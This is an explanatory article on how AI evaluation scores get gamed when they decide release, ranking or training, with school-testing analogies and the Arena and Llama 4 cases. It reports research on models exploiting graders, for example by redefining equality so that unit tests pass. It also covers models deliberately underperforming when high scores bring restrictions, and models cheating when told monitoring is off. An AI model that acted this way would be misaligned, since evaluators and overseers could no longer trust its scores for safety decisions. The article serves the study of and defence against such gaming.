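# Gaming of AI evaluations when results decide release, ranking or improvement

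## The three uses of evaluation results and the forms of gaming

An evaluation is any test of an AI model whose result someone uses. It may consist of exam questions, broken computer programs for the model to repair, or a week in which specialists try to get dangerous advice out of it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the benchmark researcher Moritz Hardt, likens benchmarks to standardized tests and describes how their results have affected funding and research. In 1987 a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped dry up funding for the field. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification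 benchmark, and many researchers turned to neural networks.

Evaluation results have three main uses:

- **Release use.** Someone decides from the result whether to deploy a model, and with which safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, test new models for the ability to help a person make biological weapons, and a worrying result calls for stronger safeguards.
- **Ranking use.** Someone compares models in public. On the Arena website (originally Chatbot Arena), visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes put the models in order.
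- **Improvement use.** A developer lets the result guide its own training choices. A team building a coding model may train trial versions on different mixtures of data, score each version on the same programming tasks, and carry on with the mixture that did best.

A single benchmark can serve all three. The score that guided training in March may appear in the launch announcement in June.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. They then train it further on examples of good answers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more frequent.

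The score also depends on what the evaluator does with the finished model. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent, so that it can, for example, open files and run programs over many steps. A capable model can get a low score if the elicitation is poor or the scaffold is badly designed.

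### Gaming and real improvement

Gaming means changing a score without a matching change in the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose one pupil studies fractions while her classmate memorises the answer key to the fractions test. Their marks rise by the same amount, but only the first pupil gets better at dividing a recipe by three. Nobody could tell the two apart from their marks alone. That would require questions that neither pupil had a chance to prepare for.

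The definition covers lowering a score as well as raising it, so a pupil who deliberately answers wrongly to stay in an easier class is also gaming the test. It applies regardless of motive, since a teacher who sincerely believes that drilling last year's paper is good teaching may still raise marks more than skill.

Most preparation falls between that of the two pupils. Practice on old exam papers teaches some fractions and some habits that help only on that exam. Education researchers have studied this middle ground for decades. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) proposed a way to separate meaningful from inflated score gains, and used it to classify kinds of test preparation by their likely effect on the conclusions a score can support.

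Two laws from outside AI describe the general problem. The first came from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who studied monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks set targets for measures of the money supply because those measures had tracked the wider economy well, but the relationships then broke down. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the swings in interest rates, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he therefore proposed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. He meant this as a humorous throwaway line. The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

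Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the social processes it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law therefore covers harm to the activity itself as well as the harm to measurement that Goodhart noticed. In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but they disagreed about whether coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests would have been acceptable, and much the same disagreement now surrounds AI benchmarks.

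### Teaching to the test in Kentucky and Texas

Schools offer unusually good evidence on the size of the problem, because American pupils often take two tests of the same subject, only one of which has consequences. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS) and rewarded or sanctioned schools largely on changes in their scores. Part of the test assessed pupils on performance tasks more complex than multiple-choice questions. Scores rose quickly, and in *The Validity of Gains in Scores* Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron asked how much of the increase reflected learning.

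They compared the state scores with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no stakes for schools. KIRIS was meant to measure similar aspects of proficiency, so the two sets of scores should have moved more or less together. But between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test and slipped slightly on the national one, according to Koretz's account in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008). Koretz called the state gains "bogus". In an earlier survey, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky's teachers gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the initial gains than improved knowledge or skills.

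That verdict applies to the early gains. By 1998 Kentucky's fourth-graders had also improved on the national reading test. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that the rise since 1994 held up after a researcher examined the effect of excluding some pupils from the national sample. There was some real progress, but nobody could have told from the state's own scores when it happened.

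In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) measured the gap by comparing gains on NAEP with gains on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, which affected pupils' graduation and the appraisal of teachers and principals. They expressed the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, to put both tests on the same scale. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, scores rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, roughly in line with the country as a whole.

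In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, Texas pupils improved on NAEP by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over four years, much more than pupils nationwide, and the state test showed a still larger gain over a similar period. An inflated score can therefore still reflect some real improvement.

The state test also gave misleading comparisons between groups of pupils and between schools. The reading gap between black and white pupils widened slightly on NAEP while it shrank on the state test, and by 1998 the gap on the state test was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. Klein and his colleagues then gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.53 (1 would mean perfect agreement, 0 none). School averages on the three outside tests correlated strongly with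 one another (0.71 to 0.88) but weakly or not at all with school averages on the state test (−0.07 to 0.21). In these schools, the state test was therefore of some use for comparing pupils but of little use for judging schools, which was one of its main purposes. Twenty schools from one part of the state are a small sample, and Klein and his colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them, but the pattern is what one would expect if some schools drilled their pupils much harder than others.

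NAEP is more trustworthy than the state test. Teachers gave the Texas test to their own pupils, the state published the questions after each round, and the next year's questions looked much like the last. NAEP uses outside administrators, each pupil answers only a sample from a large pool of questions, and nobody's job depends on the result. Pupils may try less hard on a test that does not count, but Klein and his colleagues point out that this loss of effort should be fairly constant from year to year, and so should not distort the size of a gain.

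The objection that the two tests measure different things is harder to answer. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, analysed the Texas results question by question. Differences in skills and format between the tests explained the extra gains of fourth-graders on the state test, but not the trend among eighth-graders. Even the fourth-grade finding is ambiguous, since pupils may improve on the skills a test emphasises either because the curriculum rightly stresses them or because teachers have dropped everything else. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) list different curricula among the possible causes of such discrepancies, along with teaching to the test, strategic selection of pupils and outright cheating. They also cite evidence that gains on state tests across 26 states between 2003 and 2005 exceeded gains on NAEP by a modest average of 0.08 standard deviations.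 Scaled to two years, the excess in Texas reading was about 0.09 standard deviations for white pupils and up to about 0.17 for the group that gained most.

Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argued that matching a test closely to the curriculum is not enough to make teaching to the test the same as teaching the curriculum. Any test covers only a sample of its subject, and teachers who know the sample can concentrate on it, however well it represents the rest.

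The closest AI equivalent to NAEP is a held-out test, which the developer uses neither for training nor for choosing between model versions. A developer who scores twenty versions on a secret test and keeps the best has begun to fit the model to that test, even if none of its questions entered the training data. Another remedy, the train-before-test protocol, equalises preparation instead of preventing it. The evaluator gives every model the same task-specific training before scoring it, much as if every school had to hold the same revision course.

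### The forms of gaming

Gaming of AI evaluations takes six main forms. In the table, "without intent" means that neither the developer nor the model tried to change the score.

| Form | What happens | Who can do it | Possible without intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Test questions or answers appear in the model's training data | Developer | Yes |
| Training on the test task | The developer prepares the model for a benchmark's type of question and format, without using its actual questions | Developer | Yes |
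| Selective reporting | The developer publishes the favourable results and leaves out the others | Developer | Yes |
| Grader exploitation | The model gets a passing score by misusing the scoring process instead of doing the task | Model, or a developer who builds the trick in | Yes |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately underperforms | Developer or model | No |
| Evaluation-aware behaviour | The model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it | Model, or a developer who trains it to | Yes |

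Contamination often happens by accident. Someone posts a benchmark on the web, and the developer's software collects it with the rest of the training data. Evaluators used to be able to avoid this simply by writing new questions after the model's training data ended. Reiter points out in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that this defence fails once a model can search the internet during a test and find the answers. This spoils the score in the same way as contamination, although it is not strictly contamination because nothing entered the training data.

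Training on the test task repeats the Texarkana dispute. The training improves the product if users want exactly what the benchmark asks for, but if the benchmark is meant to measure a broader ability, the training can raise the score far above that ability. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which has happened. Selective reporting can also be innocent. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so a developer who runs a test ten times and reports the best run in good faith will overstate the model's ability.

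Grader exploitation is clearest in programming tasks, where the grader is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the right outputs. Reiter describes models that bypassed the tests, so the tests could not fail, and models that redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. He attributes this to machine learning systems searching for whatever raises their reward, without distinguishing between solving the problem and what a person would call cheating. If such a trick earns reward during reinforcement learning, training makes it more frequent, even if no engineer intends it.

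Sandbagging is the only form that requires intent by definition. A developer can arrange it, for instance by training a model to fail questions about a dangerous subject, or the model can do it unprompted. A model does it "deliberately" if it could have done better under the same conditions but gave a worse answer because a low score served some end. This need not imply anything about inner experience. A low score alone doesn't establish sandbagging, because weak elicitation produces the same score without anyone intending it.

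Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions this or acts on it. Recognition alone does not change a score, since a model may note that a scenario looks artificial and still behave exactly as it would with a real customer. Gaming starts when the model's behavior changes, and an evaluator who sees only the test has no behavior outside it for comparison.

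## Working out who gains from moving a score

An evaluator may not know how a model behaves outside the test, but can usually work out beforehand who would like the score to be different. This comes before any decision about questions or scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to settle first why they are testing at all, since the purpose affects everything from the choice of benchmark to the reporting of results. To guard against gaming, the evaluator should take the purpose a little further and write down:

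1. what the result decides;
2. who gains if the score moves;
3. in which direction it has to move for them to gain;
4. who is able to move it.

Kentucky's state test decided rewards and sanctions for schools, so schools gained from higher scores, and teachers could raise those scores through test preparation. Anyone who had written this down at the start would have had good reason to distrust the early gains.

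### The incentives under each use

In a public ranking, a high score benefits others as well as the developer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how customers rely on scores because they cannot check a model's abilities themselves, and how investors fund developers that score well, which makes the next high score more valuable. It also notes that evaluators may have a conflict of interest if they take payment from the developers whose models they test, or sell those developers other services.

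Whoever chooses a benchmark's questions can also move scores, and a developer may be able to influence that choice. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that firms have an incentive to steer benchmark design towards tasks they are already good at, and that this incentive grows with the stakes and with how open the design is to private influence.

When a test decides release, a developer gains from a low score on dangerous abilities such as hacking or weapons knowledge, because it can release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. *AI Sandbagging* points out that the developer, or the AI system itself, may therefore have an incentive for the test to understate what the model can do. For tests of safe behaviour, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the developer gains from a good score. Having an incentive to distort a score doesn't mean anyone will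 act on it, and developers also have reasons to want accurate results, since they would take much of the blame if a dangerous model did harm.

A developer can have reasons both to raise and to lower a model's score on the same programming test. A high score helps to sell a coding assistant, but it may also suggest that the model could write malicious software. The evaluator should therefore answer the four questions separately for each decision that uses the test.

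A developer that uses a score to guide its own training gains nothing from a false one, which could mislead it into picking the wrong data, although some of its staff may still like having a good number to show their managers. False scores appear anyway, because staff keep whatever changes raise the number, including changes that help only on the test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, mentions one way this can happen. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in released models into new evaluations, then work to improve the results on them. OpenAI still thinks evaluations based on real use are worth running, but has become significantly more cautious about overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to particular tests that the improvement does not carry over elsewhere.

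A simulation by Dave and colleagues illustrates how this can happen without any intention to deceive. The simulated developers learn which investments raise their benchmark scores and favour those. Because the benchmarks reward different abilities from the ones customers value, a gap opens between scores and customer satisfaction. The simulation's assumptions partly build in this gap, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

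| Use | What the result decides | Who gains from a false score | Direction | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Public position, and with it customers and investment | Developer and its investors | Up | Developer; model; whoever designs or runs the benchmark |
| Release: dangerous abilities | Whether to deploy, and with which safeguards | Developer in a hurry; possibly the model | Down | Developer; model; evaluator, through weak elicitation |
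| Release: safe behaviour | Whether the model behaves well enough to deploy | Developer; possibly the model | Towards safer-looking behaviour | Developer; model; grader |
| Improvement | Which training choices to keep | Nobody overall, though a team may look better | Usually up | Staff who chase the number; the training procedure |

### Why pressure gathers near a cut-off

Many of these decisions depend on a line, such as a pass mark, a danger threshold or the score of the next model up in a ranking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing the line is worth 10 units of effort to a developer. Each point is harder to fake than the last, so the first takes 1 unit, the second takes 2, the third takes 3, and so on. Closing a 3-point gap takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units, which leaves a net gain of 4. A 4-point gap takes 10, so the developer would only break even. A 5-point gap takes 15, and the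 developer does better to leave the score alone.

Gaming is therefore worthwhile only when a model falls 1 to 3 points short. A gap of 20 points is too large to be worth closing, and a model already across the line would pass anyway. If the prize doubles to 20 units, closing a 5-point gap becomes worthwhile, so higher stakes widen the range. If each false point instead takes twice as many units to gain, closing a 3-point gap takes 12, and only gaps of 1 or 2 points are still worth closing. An evaluator can rarely change the prize but can often make false points harder to gain, for example by keeping the questions secret.

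Researchers who study how people respond to decision rules use the same calculation. In the standard version, which *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) sets out and criticises, someone with features x presents the features x′ that maximise γf(x′) − c(x, x′). Here f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts them and 0 if not, γ is the reward for acceptance, and c is the cost of the change. The formula assumes that everyone knows the rule perfectly. A developer who isn't sure where the threshold is would have to make a larger change than necessary, or risk making one that is too small to be accepted.

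People can also reach a threshold by actually improving. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) adds this option to the model and finds that when the cost of improvement is low, people choose it before manipulation becomes worthwhile. When the cost is very high, they all manipulate once doing so is worthwhile. In the invented example, if each point of real improvement costs 1.5 units, closing the 3-point gap honestly costs 4.5 units, which is less than the 6 units for gaming. If each point costs 3 units, honest improvement costs 9 units, which would still be profitable but is more than the cost of gaming.

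The same reasoning can apply to a model that benefits from staying below a threshold. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) analyses a mathematical agent that evaluators will shut down if it crosses a safety threshold during testing. The agent is readier to hold back until the test ends when the period afterwards is longer and it can gain more in that period. Whether real language models weigh the future this way would have to be tested separately.

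Schools provide clear evidence of pressure near cut-offs. New York's high-school exit exams have important cut-offs at 55 and 65 points, and for years teachers marked the papers in their pupils' own schools. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that between 2004 and 2010 teachers in New York City inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just short. Pupils who took the history exam were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64, according to Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's education school. Manipulation fell by about 80% when the state stopped schools from re-marking papers just below a cut-off, and disappeared when teachers from other schools did the marking.

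The teachers had little to gain themselves. Neither performance pay nor the system for judging schools explained the pattern, and Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to help pupils who had narrowly failed. An evaluator who asked only who profits would have missed that motive. The pupils did not all benefit either. An inflated score raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of taking the courses for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points.

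Money can have the same effect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared the auditors' readings with independent checks. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the checks found that 59% did. The auditors also reported readings just below the limit for nearly three quarters of plants, when only 19% were in that range.

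The researchers then gave some plants a different system. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool, checked a fifth of their readings and later added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement. Because the researchers combined these changes, the experiment does not show which mattered most.

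A cluster of scores on the convenient side of a threshold is therefore a useful warning sign, but detecting one takes hundreds of scores, and an AI evaluator may have only a handful of models. A single score just under a danger threshold doesn't prove gaming, but it deserves a closer look because developers can produce such scores on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging*, researchers got models to aim for a specific score on a capability test, both by prompting and by training them.

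### Experiments that change only the stated consequence

Researchers can test whether a model responds to stakes on its own by giving it the same questions under two conditions and changing only what it reads about the consequences of a high score. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported a well-known early version of this test in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* in December 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of arithmetic questions right when it had an incentive to do well, and 34% when high scores carried a penalty. The model could do the sums, so weak ability cannot explain the lower score.

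A student project, *Systematic sandbagging evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, followed this up by testing 1,011 consequences. When the prompt asked the model to reason about its goals, accuracy averaged 79%. It fell to between 18% and 24% for the consequences with the strongest effect, which concerned limits on the model's autonomy or abilities, and stayed at 96% to 97% for some that would improve its abilities. But a consequence's effect on the arithmetic score did not predict its effect on geography or vocabulary scores. A settled wish to avoid restrictions would probably have produced more consistent results, though the subjects also differed in difficulty, which makes them harder to compare.

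Apollo's result was real, but it does not generalise to every model and every wording. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave three other models a document stating either that a low score or that a high score would lead to "unlearning", the removal of an ability by further training. The models read the document every time but hardly reacted to it. When the document tied unlearning to a high score instead of a low one, Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic accuracy went from 99.8% to 99.7%, GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 97.8%, and Llama 3.3's slipped from 98.2% to 93.8%.

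Schoen and Nitishinskaya used the two-condition design to study a model during training. They told versions of OpenAI's o3 that they were taking an evaluation. In one variant, scoring above a threshold would block deployment, and in the other, scoring below it would. They read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. As reinforcement learning went on, reasoning about the test became much more common when a high score would block deployment, but did not increase when a low score would. Longer training alone cannot explain the increase, because the models had the same training in both variants.

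The comparison is about what the model wrote, and a model can reason about a test without scoring lower. In the variant that penalised high scores, the share of runs in which o3 deliberately underperformed rose from 1.7% late in that stage of training to 10.8% in the released model.

Stakes can also influence an AI grader. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges label the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, changing only one sentence about what the scores would lead to. When one judge read that high scores would get the tested model deployed to millions of users, the share of borderline harmful answers it flagged fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, though such stakes might have been a reason to be stricter. This drop, about 15 answers out of 150, was the largest shift among 72 comparisons, but in 58 of the 72 the judges flagged the same number or fewer. A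 keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequence. The obvious precaution is to leave the stakes out of the judge's instructions.

Experiments of this kind can show that a stated consequence changes a model's score, because everything else stays the same. They provide much weaker evidence of why the score changes. A model may lower its score to avoid a restriction, or because it reads the document as a hint that somebody wants a low score. The experiments also don't show how often sandbagging happens in real release tests, where evaluators have no reason to announce that a high score will block deployment. A model might still infer this, since developers publish their release policies and these policies can end up in training data.

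A small reaction to a staged scenario may mean only that the model did not believe it. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) instructed models to pursue a hidden goal only when they felt safe from oversight. The models often dismissed reassuring notices as too convenient, so the researchers trained them on invented documents that made the notices believable. On programming tasks that honest code could not pass, one model that was told monitoring was down cheated in 16% of attempts before this training and 58% after it. But these models had been instructed to behave this way, and none of the 13 models the researchers tried without such instructions did so reliably.

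The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, likewise said that models had scored lower under threat of restrictions in some experimental settings, and found that current systems did not consistently show the wider set of oversight-evading abilities in deployment. This gives an evaluator enough reason to list the model among those that might move a release score, without assuming that it will. A simple check is to run a sample of the real questions under both stated consequences. A large difference shows that the model can do better than its lower score, but a small one is inconclusive because the model may have detected that the consequences were invented.

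## How developers raise a public ranking without a better model

A developer can raise its score in a public ranking without improving its model in several ways. It can train on the test's questions or similar ones, try many versions and publish the best result, submit a version it never releases, or pick the tests and conditions that suit its model. It can also benefit from quoting an old benchmark whose scores no longer mean much. Only some of these practices break any rules.

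### Contamination

Many benchmarks draw on material that was already on the web. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 programming tasks based on real bugs in open-source projects, which publish their repaired code. A model trained on that code may have seen the answer to a task before the benchmark existed.

A developer can search its own training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates and tasks with a similar meaning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research showing that exact matching alone misses paraphrased test questions, and that contamination can also arrive indirectly, through training sets derived from a benchmark.

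Outsiders can rarely search the training data, so they have to look for traces of the test questions in the model. The best evidence is a detail the model could not have worked out, such as the exact wording of a question or a name a programmer chose arbitrarily. A sharp drop in score on newly written questions is also suspicious, although it is hard to make them exactly as difficult as the old ones. A model that fails to recite a question may still have learned from it, so this failure is only weak evidence that the question was not in the training data.

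### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) introduced the term "training on the test task" for preparing a model for a benchmark without using any of the benchmark's questions. For example, some developers mix question-and-answer material into the first stage of training, and others choose the mixture of training data that produces the best benchmark scores.

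To measure the effect, they took 56 base models, meaning models that have been through only the first stage of training. They tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about world knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical problems that take several steps. Models trained with more computing power score higher, so a fair comparison between old and new models has to allow for that. The researchers fitted this equation:

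A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

Here A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, cₑ is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, α is how fast accuracy rises after that, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones. θ is therefore the newer models' lead at equal computing power, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

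The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. When only copies of the older models got the extra training, they pulled ahead of the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had.

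Memorised questions could in principle explain the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues tested the models on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and the newer models had no lead under that method. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorising the questions would have helped under both methods, so the lead came mostly from the newer models being better at multiple choice. The lead also almost disappeared on MMLU itself when the researchers removed the lettered options.

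This can distort a ranking badly. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but afterwards none of the three model families stood out. These effects were measured on models from a few years ago with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so their sizes can't be carried over to current models. The pattern did also appear in 36 models that had been through later stages of training.

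Despite this result, the newer models' lead may be worth something. Practice on multiple-choice questions teaches a model little that customers want, but a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may really be better at mathematics.

Training on the test task is harder to detect than contamination because there are no copied test questions to search for. The practice questions can all differ from the test questions, and a developer who chooses data by benchmark score may not have added any practice questions at all. It is also usually within the rules, which ban training on test questions but allow relevant practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage and which the organisers let everyone do. The researchers think banning training on the test task would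 be as futile as banning altitude training, and recommend the train-before-test protocol instead. Outsiders can still check whether a model's lead disappears when the same questions are asked in a different format.

### Private trials and the best of many scores

Arena turns its visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. An AI model rated 400 points above another should win about ten times for each loss. Because each rating is based on a limited number of votes, it can be somewhat too high or too low by chance.

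Developers can enter unreleased models in Arena under anonymous labels and see the scores privately. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta tested 27 anonymous models between January and March 2025, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10. Including Arena's separate ranking for image tasks, Meta's total was 43. They found none from academic laboratories. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

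Suppose that 27 variants are equally good, and that chance errors in their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of coming out more than 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or nearly half. To find the average error of the best score, let φ be the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) the probability that one draw falls below x. The best of n scores then exceeds the true rating on average by

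σ · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. For n = 27 the integral is about 2.0, so the published score is expected to be about 20 points too high, although every vote was honest and no variant was better than another. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts:

| Equally good variants tried | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
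| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

An error of 10 points is realistic for a short trial. Against evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, the standard deviation of the rating error is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before it lists a model, and 6 points after 3,000.

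In practice, variants usually differ in quality, and choosing one that really is better is legitimate. If the true ratings of the 27 also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured ratings will have a standard deviation of about 14. The variant with the highest measured rating will then appear about 28 points better than average, but users will get a model that is only about 14 points better.

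Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena's operators replied in *Our response* that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer benefits from noise when it can publish the higher score and discard the lower one.

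Arena had a stronger case on the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the detailed account. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, those figures imply spreads of about 65 and 27 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 trials and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. The calculation above gives a gain of the same order of magnitude for that many votes. A simulated gain of 50 or 100 points would have to come largely from real differences between the variants, which do not distort the ranking, or from trials much shorter than Arena's.

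New votes shrink the error if enough of them arrive. If a variant scored 20 points too high after 1,000 trial votes then collects 2,000 more, and the score counts all 3,000 equally, the expected excess falls to about 7 points. But a developer gets most of the publicity at launch, when there are few new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, still allows several private variants. It marks their scores as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after release, and this label tells readers that a score may still be too high.

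The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that large laboratories submit more models because they make more. Most of the critics worked for Cohere, which had models in the ranking, and they disclosed this. Arena was defending its own rules. It did not dispute the count of 27 variants.

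Private trials also give a developer the questions that Arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also studied training on the test task by varying the share of Arena data in a fixed amount of training data. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't establish how much a model would gain with human voters.

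### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In its announcement Meta quoted an Arena rating of 1417, which put Maverick in second place, but the rating was for an "experimental chat version". When Arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

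Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version ranked fifth when Arena applied "style control", which corrects for features such as length and formatting. Presentation therefore explains part of its success with voters, but this correction alone still leaves it far above 32nd place.

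The fall in rank makes the gap in quality look larger than it was. The Decoder noted that rating differences between models were often marginal, and that some older models ranked above newer, widely used ones. The released model was respectable, though it was not the version that had come second. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts it 15th of 101 at the time of its release on an index that combines many benchmarks.

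Meta told the press that this was a chat-optimised version and that it was testing several. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the name Meta submitted included the word "Experimental". The ranking did not show that the result didn't apply to the model readers could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena blamed Meta for not making this clearer and promised to change the rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test sets, and attributed the uneven quality users noticed to services that had not yet set the model up properly.

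Later accounts suggest that the practice went beyond Arena. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta had admitted using unreleased versions, each tuned for particular tasks. The public evidence is much more detailed for Arena than for the other benchmarks.

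A reader can catch this kind of substitution by comparing the exact name beside the score with the name of the product on sale. A much lower score in an independent test of the released version is also a warning sign.

### Choosing the tests and the conditions

A developer can mislead readers even if it reports only true scores for the model it sells. If two models are equally good and chance decides which one scores higher on each of 20 benchmarks, each model will lead on about ten. Each developer can then publish a table of only the benchmarks its model won.

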